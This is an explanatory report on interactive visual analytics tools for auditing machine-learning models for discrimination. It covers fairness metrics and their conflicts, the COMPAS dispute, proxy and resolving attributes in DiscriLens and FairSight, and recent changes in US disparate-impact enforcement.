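# Visual analytics tools for auditing machine-learning models for discrimination: what they must offer and what their users must know

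## What an audit for discrimination measures and what visual tools add

Visual analytics tools for fairness auditing use linked interactive charts to let a person explore whether a machine-learning model treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. These models make or inform yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a university admits an applicant or a judge releases a defendant. A model learns its rule from records of past cases rather than from a programmer's instructions, so it can pick up an unfair pattern that nobody intended. Deleting gender from the records does not solve the problem, because a model can reconstruct gender from other attributes such as address and occupation (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*).

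An audit for discrimination systematically checks whether a model's outputs disadvantage some group of people. It starts from a protected attribute, a characteristic on which decisions should not depend, and a protected group, the people the auditor wants to protect, who share a value of that attribute. Which attributes count depends on the application; *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives race, gender, caste and religion as examples. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes allocation harms from quality-of-service harms. An allocation harm occurs when a system hands out opportunities or resources unevenly, such as when a program selects Black patients for extra care less often than equally ill white patients. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people, such as when image software makes more errors on women with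 darker skin.

### Three fairness metrics

A fairness metric measures how a model's outcomes or errors differ between groups, or between similar individuals. Three group metrics matter most for what follows. In the formulas, A = 1 for members of the protected group and A = 0 for everyone else. Y = 1 if the person truly qualifies (for example, would repay the loan), and Ŷ = 1 if the model gives the favourable answer. P(x | y) is the share of people meeting condition y who also meet condition x.

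Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Demographic parity requires a model to give favorable decisions to two groups at the same rate. Bellamy and colleagues' software expresses any departure from parity as either the difference between the two rates or their ratio. The check is easy because an auditor needs only the decisions and the group memberships. Wang and colleagues count the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission among the bodies that have relied on this measure. Weerts and colleagues, however, keep legal terms out of their documentation because fairness in AI and anti-discrimination law are related but distinct.

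The second metric looks only at people who qualify. The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of them whom the model approves, and the requirement is that this share be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

Calibration concerns models that give each person a score S, which someone then turns into a decision by choosing a cut-off. A score is calibrated across groups if it carries the same meaning in each, so that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, the same proportion turn out to qualify whichever group they belong to. For every score s:

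P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0)

Both of these metrics need a trustworthy record of who qualified, and that record is often unreliable. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing medical models before use, cites a hospital risk score that used predicted spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness. Groups with poor access to care had cost less, so the score routed Black patients away from care programmes. The score was still calibrated within groups, and standard parity checks could not have caught the fault.

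Other metrics measure individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. To use them, somebody has to decide which people are similar, which is itself difficult.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose an unprotected group and a protected group have 100 members each, and 50 people in the unprotected group and 20 in the protected group truly qualify. A perfect classifier approves everyone who qualifies and no one else. It makes no errors in either group, so the true positive rates are equal. But 50% of the unprotected group and 20% of the protected group receive the favourable outcome, which violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

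The model can close that gap only by making mistakes. If it approves 35 people from each group, choosing qualified people first, it rejects 15 qualified members of the unprotected group and accepts 15 unqualified members of the protected one. The true positive rates are then 70% and 100%, so the 30-point gap has moved to that metric. Approving 50 people from each group makes both true positive rates 100%. But all 50 approved members of the unprotected group are qualified, compared with only 20 of the 50 in the protected group, so approval is weaker evidence that a member of the protected group is qualified.

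This arithmetic can't settle whether the original 30-point difference amounts to discrimination, because that depends on why the groups differ and on which attributes an auditor accepts as good reasons for a difference (resolving attributes) or rejects as stand-ins for the protected attribute (proxy attributes).

The conflict is sharper for real models, which make errors. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly qualify. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) summarises a theorem that two research teams proved at about the same time. Under this theorem, if base rates differ between groups, a model that makes errors cannot satisfy calibration and two balance conditions together. The first condition is that qualified people receive the same average score in each group, and the second is the same requirement for unqualified people. The classifier in the example is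 exempt because its predictions are perfect.

A version for plain yes-or-no decisions takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, t its true positive rate and v its precision, the share of approved people who qualify; equal precision is the yes-or-no counterpart of calibration. Approved and qualified people make up t·p of the group. Since they are a fraction v of all those approved, approved but unqualified people make up t·p·(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom the model approves:

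false positive rate = t · [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − v) / v]

If two groups have the same true positive rate t and the same positive predictive value v but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ, unless v is 100% or the model approves no qualified people. In the example, if t and v are both 80%, the model approves 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people in the group with the higher base rate, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people in the other. The false positive rates are therefore 20% (10 of 50) and 5% (4 of 80). Bellibatlu and colleagues credit the impossibility result to a 2017 paper by Chouldechova.

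The standard example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to rate the risk that a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis that, in Bellibatlu and colleagues' summary, showed a disparity in false positives by race. A positive prediction here is the unfavourable one, a high-risk rating, and Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more likely than comparable white defendants to receive it. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the charge. A later study cited by Cabrera and colleagues found the program well calibrated, with scores about equally accurate for both groups relative to their base rates. Bellamy and colleagues describe the dispute as fundamentally about which metric is right, and the formula shows how both findings can be true. When recorded rates of reoffending differ between groups, equal precision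 and equal true positive rates lead to a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher recorded rate. The theorem makes some gap unavoidable, but it does not establish how large a gap is acceptable or that the disparity in COMPAS was as small as it could have been.

### The software toolkits and their charts

An auditor therefore has to choose among many metrics. Bellamy and colleagues refer to a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Their toolkit, AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018 as a free Python package, came with more than 71 metrics, nine algorithms for reducing bias and a component that explains what a metric's result means. They argue that no single metric suits every context and that users should choose based on their subject-matter expertise and worldview. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*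 (2022), people often commend the package for its coverage.

Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and passed to independent governance in 2021. Its central operation is to compute an ordinary performance measure, such as accuracy, separately for each group. Fairlearn's *Assessment*, a guide from around the end of 2020, works through 16 invented records in four groups. Recall is 0.5 overall, but 0.75 in one group, 0.5 in another and zero in the remaining two. Each zero depends on a single qualified person, which shows how unreliable recall can be for small groups. When the guide adds a second attribute, one of the resulting combinations has no members, so the software returns no value for it.

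The same guide describes an interactive dashboard. One panel showed the chosen performance measure for each group and split the errors into predictions that were too high and too low. Another showed a bar chart of the rate at which each group received the positive prediction. To compare several models, a scatter plot showed each model's performance against its disparity between groups, and clicking a point opened that model's details. Fairlearn's developers planned to move this dashboard to a separate package, raiwidgets. The charts in Fairlearn's *Plotting* are static and form a grid, with one bar chart per metric and one bar per group. The page cautions that the automatic range of the vertical axis can mislead.

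Google developed its two tools around TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. Fairness Indicators, which Google (2019) launched bundled with the What-If Tool, computes common fairness metrics for very large datasets. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* describes a display of performance by user group, with confidence intervals and results at several cut-offs. The What-If Tool is more exploratory. According to Google Research's *The What-If Tool*, users can edit one person's data and rerun the model to see whether the prediction changes, all without writing code. The tool can also search for counterfactuals, which are similar cases with a different outcome, and shift the cut-off to satisfy a chosen fairness principle. Cabrera and colleagues object that it does not help users audit specific subgroups. That may be too harsh, since the OECD's catalogue entry *What-if tool* lists investigating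 fairness over subsets of a dataset among the tool's functions.

Of the four, Fairlearn shows the clearest signs of active maintenance in 2026. The piwheels package listing *fairlearn* dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for version 0.15.0, now in development. AI Fairness 360 has had little recent activity. The last release listed in piwheels' *aif360* is version 0.6.1, from 8 April 2024, and DepScope, a package monitor, still listed that version as the latest in May 2026. In June, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed 210 open issues and no change to the code for over a year.

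RepositoryStats dates the What-If Tool's latest release, version 1.8.1, to October 2021. PyPI's *witwidget* still offered that version in November 2026, although Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code in September 2024. The evidence for Fairness Indicators is indirect. Piwheels' *tensorflow-model-analysis* dates the newest version of the tool's companion library to June 2025. An auditor who wants current software can therefore use a well-maintained library with static charts, but the What-If Tool, which is the one built most fully around interaction, has had no release in five years.

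Bellibatlu and colleagues still use the older toolkits AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn as their points of comparison, and fault them for lacking formal pass-or-fail tests with confidence intervals. Fairlearn's user guide now has a page on estimating confidence intervals, but Fairlearn still lacks a rule for deciding from an interval whether a model passes.

### What the systems of 2019 and 2020 added

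Visual analytics combines computation with linked interactive charts to support a person's judgement. A selection in one chart changes what the others show, so a user can go from a suspicious number to the people it describes. Three research systems applied this approach to fairness: FairVis, by Cabrera and colleagues at Georgia Tech; FairSight, by Ahn and Lin (2019) at the University of Pittsburgh; and DiscriLens, by Wang and colleagues in Hong Kong and Beijing.

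Wang and colleagues complained that most of the toolkits divided people by one protected attribute and drew only basic charts. Fairlearn's guide from the same year does show metrics for combinations of attributes, but the user still has to name the attributes in advance and read the results off a list. That is a serious limit when the harm falls on a combination nobody thought to check. Cabrera and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study of commercial software that infers gender from photographs of faces. Overall accuracy was around 90%, but it was as low as 65% for darker-skinned women and close to 100% for lighter-skinned men. The researchers found some difference by sex or skin colour alone, but the large gaps appeared only when they combined the two.

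FairVis suggests subgroups, or sets of people who share particular attribute values, and shows several metrics for each of them side by side. DiscriLens also searches for subgroups, but it takes into account the user's judgement of which differences are justified and draws the overlaps between the subgroups it finds. FairSight examines ranked lists from which a decision-maker picks the top candidates. It traces possible bias from the data through the model to the final ranking and offers ways to reduce it.

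Each paper lists what such a tool should do. The DiscriLens list is the fullest for auditing, and the table shows it beside the closest goals of the other two systems.

| DiscriLens goal | Nearest FairVis goal | Nearest FairSight requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Customise the definition:** the user sets the protected, proxy and resolving attributes and the size of gap that counts | No direct equivalent; users specify their own subgroups and select metrics | Examine different notions of fairness; choose the protected attribute and group |
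| **Measure the degree:** how large the gap is and how many people it affects | Combine an overview with detailed information on subgroup performance | Understand and measure bias, with summary scores for fairness and for ranking quality |
| **Identify the condition:** the attribute values that describe the affected people | Generate user-specified subgroups quickly; suggest under-performing ones | Diagnose which attributes may be a source of bias |
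| **Depict the distribution:** how discrimination varies among and within subgroups | Show each subgroup in relation to others; find similar subgroups | Show how individuals and groups are spread out at each stage, down to single people |
| **Compare:** between models and between subgroups | Compare two subgroups side by side | Compare several rankings for fairness and quality |
| No equivalent goal | No equivalent goal | Mitigate bias in the data, the model or the ranking |

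The match is loosest in the first row. In DiscriLens, users customise the definition mainly by deciding which attributes justify a difference, and one metric is set by default. In FairVis, users choose between metrics, and one of the tool's design challenges is to show the trade-offs between them. This challenge follows directly from the impossibility result.

The lists also have different origins. Cabrera and colleagues developed their five goals from six challenges they identified in auditing for bias, most of which they supported with earlier research. Ahn and Lin derived four requirements, broken down into seven tasks, from their own framework, which divides the work into understanding, measuring, identifying and mitigating bias. Wang and colleagues drew their five goals from the literature on algorithmic discrimination and from discussions with two machine-learning experts. They also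 interviewed domain experts later, while trying out alternative designs for the chart of overlapping subgroups.

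## Protected, proxy and resolving attributes

A DiscriLens audit depends mostly on the distinction between proxy and resolving attributes, which comes from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* by Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017). They started from a dispute about the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell attributed the gap to women applying more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. After adjustment for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus and colleagues wanted to state precisely when such an explanation clears a decision of discrimination.

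### Paths in a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which each attribute is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In the Berkeley case, one arrow runs from gender to choice of department and another from department to the admission decision. If the admissions staff took gender itself into account, a third arrow runs directly from gender to the decision. A directed path is any route that follows the arrows, and an attribute blocks a path if it lies on that path between the two ends.

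The paths that matter start at the protected attribute, A. An attribute is resolving if A influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy is an attribute that A influences and that we choose to label as a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues have in mind an observable attribute, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home, that correlates strongly with A but should not affect the prediction. They separate proxies from A partly because an experiment can easily change the name on an application but cannot change a person's race.

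Two criteria follow, and they start from opposite presumptions:

- A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if at least one directed path runs from A to the decision without passing through a resolving attribute. This is the sceptic's view, in which every influence of A is suspect until something justifies it.
- A decision shows *potential proxy discrimination* if at least one directed path from A to the decision passes through a proxy. This is the benevolent view, in which every influence of A is acceptable unless it travels through a proxy.

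The word "potential" is there because influences along several paths can cancel out. A model is free of proxy discrimination proper if setting the proxy to any value q or q′ leaves the chance of a favourable decision unchanged:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(proxy = q)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(proxy = q′))

The notation do(proxy = q) means that the proxy is set to q from outside, as in an experiment, rather than by selecting people who already have that value. Suppose that living in a certain district lowers a pupil's test score by 5 points, through its schools, and that a model admits applicants on their scores. Deleting the postcode from the model's inputs does not remove the district's effect, because the score still carries it. To cancel the effect, the model needs the postcode as an input so that it can add the 5 points back. Deletion is enough only when the proxy affects none of the other inputs. Estimating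 the 5 points is also a causal problem. If race affects where pupils live and also affects their scores by other routes, the difference in average scores between districts mixes the district's effect with that of race.

The framework also turns the choice between fairness metrics into a choice about which attributes to accept as resolving. If an auditor accepts none, the ban on unresolved discrimination becomes a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the only resolving attribute is whether the person truly qualifies, the ban becomes a counterpart of equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

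The two criteria can give different results. In the district example, race influences postcode, postcode influences the score, and the score influences admission. An auditor who labels postcode a proxy and the score a resolving attribute will find potential proxy discrimination along that path, because it runs through postcode, but no unresolved discrimination, because the score blocks the path.

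### How DiscriLens simplifies the definitions

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their framework works only if somebody can construct a valid causal graph. Wang and colleagues ask for much less. DiscriLens compares the protected group with everyone else among people who are alike in the relevant respects, and the labels determine which respects are relevant. For a subgroup whose attributes S take the values s, the risk difference is

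RD(s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, S = s) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, S = s)

S must include every resolving attribute and no proxy attribute. It may also include context attributes, which are neither. The tool flags the subgroup if the risk difference in either direction exceeds the threshold τ.

The software suggests resolving attributes by using a search algorithm to infer the direct causes of the outcome from the data. It excludes the protected attribute and any proxies the user has named, then proposes the rest, which the user can change. Users need to check these suggestions critically. If admissions staff used to mark down applicants from certain districts, postcode is a direct cause of the outcome, and the algorithm may propose it as a justification. The user would then have to remove it.

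The simplification has other drawbacks. The risk difference compares observed shares and involves no intervention, so it does not test for proxy discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it. Where the two causal criteria disagree, DiscriLens in effect follows the one based on resolving attributes, because it compares applicants with equal scores and so leaves out any effect the district had on those scores.

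### The admissions example and Simpson's paradox

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with invented applicants to two majors, computer science (CS) and electrical engineering (EE). The following counts reproduce their percentages.

| Applicants | Men applying | Men accepted | Women applying | Women accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS, low score | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 20% for both |
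| CS, high score | 5 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 60% for both |
| EE, low score | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 40% for both |
| EE, high score | 15 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 80% for both |
| All | 50 | 25 | 50 | 21 | 50% for men, 42% for women |

Overall, women's acceptance rate is 8 percentage points lower than men's. Test scores don't explain the gap, since each sex has 30 low scorers and 20 high scorers. The gap arises because 35 of the 50 women apply to CS, compared with 15 of the 50 men, and CS accepts a smaller share of applicants at every score. Among applicants with the same score and major, men and women have the same chance of acceptance.

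This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses once someone divides the data into subgroups. At Berkeley it reversed. The result depends on which attributes the auditor uses for the division:

| Attributes accepted as resolving | Subgroup | Women | Men | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 42% | 50% | −8 |
| Score | Low score | 26.7% | 33.3% | −6.7 |
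| Score | High score | 65% | 75% | −10 |
| Major | CS | 37.1% | 33.3% | +3.8 |
| Major | EE | 53.3% | 57.1% | −3.8 |
| Score and major | Each of the four | Equal | Equal | 0 |

With major as the only resolving attribute, women appear to have an advantage in CS and a disadvantage in EE. If scores are also a resolving attribute, neither is real, because the women who apply to CS have better scores than the men, and the women who apply to EE have worse scores.

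Now suppose the auditor labels major a proxy. She might believe that schools steer girls away from the physics courses that EE requires, and that the university should not pass the effect on. Score is then the only resolving attribute, and women are 6.7 points behind among low scorers and 10 points behind among high scorers. With a threshold of 5 points, DiscriLens would flag both subgroups, whereas it flags nothing when major counts as resolving. If women had been accepted at the men's rate for their score, 25 of them would have got in instead of 21. The verdict has reversed although no applicant, score or decision has changed. (At the 25-point threshold that Wang and colleagues use in one of their case studies, the tool would flag nothing under either label.)

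### Why an auditor cannot read the label off the data

If the categories in the table were two districts instead of "CS" and "EE", and every number stayed the same, many people who accepted major as a good reason for the gap would reject district. The correlation with gender would be identical, with 70% of women and 30% of men in the first category. Auditors therefore cannot use correlation with the protected attribute to tell proxies from resolving attributes, because the protected attribute influences both by definition.

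An attribute's predictive power does not show whether it is a proxy or a resolving attribute. A postcode may help to predict who repays a loan and still be an unacceptable basis for refusing one. Wang and colleagues accept that these labels have no ground truth, and a professor who tried their tool warned, "Two analysts might draw opposite conclusions." Kilbertus's later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes the labels as "deliberate judgment calls" about which causal influences are fair.

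Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that, even after everybody has agreed on the resolving attributes, no criterion that uses only the observed data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. They constructed two worlds with the same statistics. In the first, group membership affects a resolving attribute, such as a qualification, and the qualification alone determines people's chances of success. The most accurate predictor uses only the qualification, so it shows no unresolved discrimination. In the second, group membership affects success directly, and the most accurate predictor adds group membership to another attribute. That sum equals the qualification for every person, so the two predictors give identical outputs, but the second shows unresolved discrimination because it uses group membership itself.

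The theorem's two worlds match only because certain numbers cancel exactly. Under the usual assumption that such coincidences don't occur, it is sometimes possible to tell the two apart from data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors. For a DiscriLens user, the theorem means that a risk difference of zero in every subgroup is good evidence of equal treatment only when there is also a believable account of how the data came about.

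### Hard cases

*State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives an easy example of a proxy. Whether someone plays the mobile game Candy Crush helps a model predict the person's sex and has no other use. Most attributes are harder to classify because they do have some other use.

Postcode is a proxy for race in Wang and colleagues' account of university admissions, because some neighbourhoods are mostly black and an applicant's address should not affect admission. For home insurance, a postcode also indicates whether the house stands on a flood plain. An insurer can often use measured flood risk instead of the postcode, which keeps the information relevant to the decision and discards much of the rest.

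Gaps in an employment record are harder to classify. Suppose more women than men have them because more women leave work to care for children. An employer might count a gap against an applicant because skills go out of date, which is a job-related reason. It might also take the gap as a sign of weak commitment, which comes close to penalising motherhood. Whether the gap is a proxy or a resolving attribute then depends on the job, since five years away probably matters much more for a surgeon than for a receptionist. If the employer can test the relevant skill directly, the case for treating the gap as resolving becomes much weaker.

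A criminal record can be partly a proxy and partly a resolving attribute. It may reflect both conduct that bears on a job and heavier policing of the neighbourhood where the applicant grew up. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a complete treatment would judge each path separately, not each attribute, but they consider this tedious in practice and expect the two labels to cover most relevant scenarios. DiscriLens has the same limitation, since it either includes an attribute in its definition of likeness or leaves it out. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the results of different settings before drawing a conclusion, which seems the honest approach for a mixed attribute. In the admissions example, the auditor would report no gap if major justifies the difference, and gaps of 6.7 and 10 points if it does not. Where the records allow it, splitting the attribute is better still, for example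 by separating convictions for job-related offences from mere arrests.

### Justified differences in law

US law has long had its own test for such explanations. Under that law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, traces the doctrine's history in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an employer's requirement that workers have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

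A claim that reaches trial now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Business necessity serves roughly the same purpose as a resolving label, but an employer has to prove business necessity in court, whereas a DiscriLens user only has to select the label. The risk difference also includes nothing like the legal search for a less harmful alternative. That search would help with the employment gap, where a direct test of skill might serve the employer just as well.

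Since 2025 the federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department says the Office's opinion of 9 June 2026 helps implement Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of that liability. The Office concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. It considers a practice a business necessity if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and it presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are job related. Under this reading, nearly every criterion an employer might use becomes, by default, what DiscriLens calls a resolving attribute.

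The Office's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that discarding the exam was itself unlawful discrimination. An auditor who finds a gap and closes it by adjusting for group membership may run a similar legal risk. But the case concerns the remedy, and it does not show that a merely convenient criterion justifies a gap. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute the opinion more broadly, arguing in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) that the Office mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose.

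Federal enforcement has shrunk quickly. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its own regulations for federally funded programmes in December 2025. The EEOC has stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The law firm notes that one commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, denounced the agency's enforcement plan and pointed to biases in the AI tools that employers increasingly use. Other agencies followed in 2026:

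- In June the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) carried the news).
- In July the Education Department dropped its rule for schools, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- By August the Federal Trade Commission had ended enforcement too, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
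- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. It also sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Title VII has not changed. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under it. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) also stresses that the opinion cannot alter existing law. An employer in the United States therefore has less to fear from federal agencies than it did in 2024, but it still needs to know which of its gaps it could justify in court.

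Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The justification must address whether a less harmful alternative exists. An employer that prefers applicants from nearby postcodes because they are more likely to arrive on time could well satisfy the Office's reading of business necessity. In the EU, it would also have to explain why it did not just ask applicants whether they could be punctual.

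### When attributes are missing

An auditor who does not know which people belong to the protected group cannot compute a risk difference. This information is commonly missing in lending, where regulation often forbids the use of protected attributes in decisions. In *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) address the problem by training a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other data. When the lending model rejects a woman, their software searches for the smallest changes to her record, such as a higher income or a shorter loan, that would win approval. The classifier then predicts whether the altered record belongs to a woman or a man. If the lending model tends to approve altered records only when they are classified as men's, it probably relies on attributes that carry information about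 sex.

The method can detect combinations of attributes that simple correlations miss, but it does not show whether an attribute is a proxy or a resolving attribute. A higher income may be what leads the classifier to predict that a record belongs to a man, yet income is among the strongest candidates for a resolving attribute in lending. The classifier also has to be trained on records that include the protected attribute, and its predictions may be less accurate for some groups. Cornacchia and colleagues cite research in which Native American and multiracial identities were hard to infer from surname and residence.

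Another option is to collect the protected attribute with privacy safeguards. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in Europe, where the AI Act requires providers of hiring systems to check them for bias, but the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data such as ethnicity by default. The AI Act allows an exception for bias checks with strong safeguards. One such safeguard splits each person's answer into two masked numbers. If the answer is 1 and the random mask is 37, the employer stores 38 and a trusted third party stores −36. Neither number reveals the answer, but a joint encrypted computation can use their average, which is 1, to calculate the hiring rate for each group.

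People still have to volunteer their data. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe, who prioritized privacy when they ranked the features of such a scheme directly. In simulated choices between schemes, the fairness goal and payment mattered more than privacy. Adding random noise to the published totals also protects privacy, but it works poorly for subgroup audits. He and colleagues cite a finding that reliable fairness metrics need about 1,000 people at one level of protection and more than 5,000 at a level ten times stricter. Few subgroups as narrow as low-scoring women in one department are that large.

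A missing resolving attribute causes a different error. Without major in the admissions records, a process that treats men and women alike within each major shows gaps of 6.7 and 10 points. Conversely, if the women applying to CS had stronger portfolios than the men and nobody recorded portfolios, equal acceptance rates would conceal a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues leave unrecorded attributes out of their analysis and assume that their effects will fall below the threshold, which they acknowledge can fail. It would fail here because a threshold high enough to exclude the gaps caused by omitting major would also exclude real discrimination of up to 10 points.

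An auditor can still run some checks when the protected attribute or a resolving attribute is not recorded. If she has access to the model, she can change a suspected proxy in the inputs, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes. This test doesn't require the protected attribute, but it misses any influence that attribute has through other inputs. If the protected attribute is recorded but a resolving attribute is missing, she can still measure the gap between groups and track it over time, provided she describes it as unexplained and not as discrimination.

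## How users set the definition of discrimination in a tool

In the admissions example, the same records showed either no gap or gaps of up to 10 points, depending on whether the auditor accepted major as a justification. An auditing tool has to let its users make that choice. Wang and colleagues say users should control the protected attribute, the proxies, the resolving attributes and the threshold τ. Developers can't fix these settings in advance because, to take their example, deciding by age is discrimination in some fields but not in others.

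Two of the settings are easy to use. In DiscriLens, the user names a protected group, such as women, and sets the threshold with a slider. The software handles one protected attribute at a time, so someone concerned about sex, race and age has to run three audits. Labelling the remaining attributes is harder, because the user needs some basis for each judgement. DiscriLens suggests a list, FairSight shows how much each attribute differs between groups, and Silva and D-BIAS draw a causal graph.

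### A suggested list that the user corrects

Building a complete causal graph takes a lot of prior knowledge. DiscriLens avoids most of this work by searching only for the direct causes of the outcome, which is called local causal discovery. Its algorithm, Fast Greedy Equivalence Search, adds and removes arrows step by step and keeps the changes that make the graph fit the data better. The suggested list contains the direct causes it finds, except the protected attribute and any named proxies.

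The user corrects the list in a row of small charts, one per attribute. Each chart shows how many people have each value and how many of them received the favourable outcome. Dragging an attribute in or out changes its label, and the flagged subgroups update in every view.

Wang and colleagues tried DiscriLens with a professor who had taught for more than ten years. The models predicted whether each student's test score would exceed 69. Female students were the protected group, and the threshold was 25 percentage points. DiscriLens suggested four resolving attributes: how often a student viewed announcements, how often they raised a hand, days of absence, and "relationship", which records either the father or the mother. The professor accepted all four. The tool flagged no subgroup, although male and female students had different shares of high scores in the training data. He guessed that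 the resolving attributes explained the difference, perhaps because female students missed fewer days. When he removed absence days and relationship from the list, discriminatory subgroups appeared.

Wang and colleagues treat this as confirmation of his guess, and it does show that the two attributes together kept the gaps below the threshold. But because he removed both at once, it's unclear which one mattered, and the result gives no reason to think that either is a good justification. Absence is a plausible one, since students who miss lessons learn less. Relationship is much harder to defend. The algorithm listed it for statistical reasons and an experienced teacher was satisfied with it, but a school would struggle to explain why the parent named on the form should excuse a gap between boys and girls.

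Suggestions save time, but users may examine them too little. Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski (2021) found that recommendations in fairness tools helped people quickly reach answers that satisfied them, but people saw less information. A tool could counter this by showing what happens when each suggested attribute is removed on its own.

An attribute that directly affects the outcome can itself result from discrimination. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) warns that holding such an attribute constant can give a misleading estimate. For instance, if a teacher discouraged girls from raising their hands, comparing girls and boys who raised their hands equally often would hide part of the harm.

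### Differences between groups as evidence

FairSight shows the user evidence about each attribute, and she decides how to label it. For each attribute, a table shows two bar charts, one per group (men and women, for example), and a score that Ahn and Lin call correlation. The score is actually a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one group's distribution would have to change to match the other's. For an attribute with two values, coded 0 and 1, it equals the difference between the shares of each group with the value 1. In the admissions example, 70% of women and 30% of men apply to CS, so major would score 0.40. The test score, which is either high or low, would get 0 because it is high for 40% of each sex.

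Ahn and Lin demonstrate the system with a fictional credit analyst, Julia, who wants to choose the best loan applicants without disadvantaging women. She works with 250 people from a German credit dataset, half of them women, and starts by selecting the top 45. Her main fairness measure adds up the truly creditworthy people selected from each sex, giving more weight to higher ranks. It then divides the women's total by the men's, so equal totals give a ratio of 1.

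Her first ranking uses nine attributes, including sex, and the ratio is only 0.3. She removes sex, then sees that marital status has a correlation score of 0.62, because almost all the men are single and most of the women are married or divorced. She removes marital status too, and the ratio rises to 0.53.

Next she looks at account status, which has a correlation score of 0.28 and the highest "distortion" score, 0.44. The distortion score measures how closely a feature is associated with the applicants whose rank fits worst with their similarity to other people. She removes account status, although Ahn and Lin call it a "qualification feature", and the ratio rises only to about 0.6. When she then switches to a fairness-aware algorithm, the ratio rises much further, to 1.26, which is closer to 1 but now favours women.

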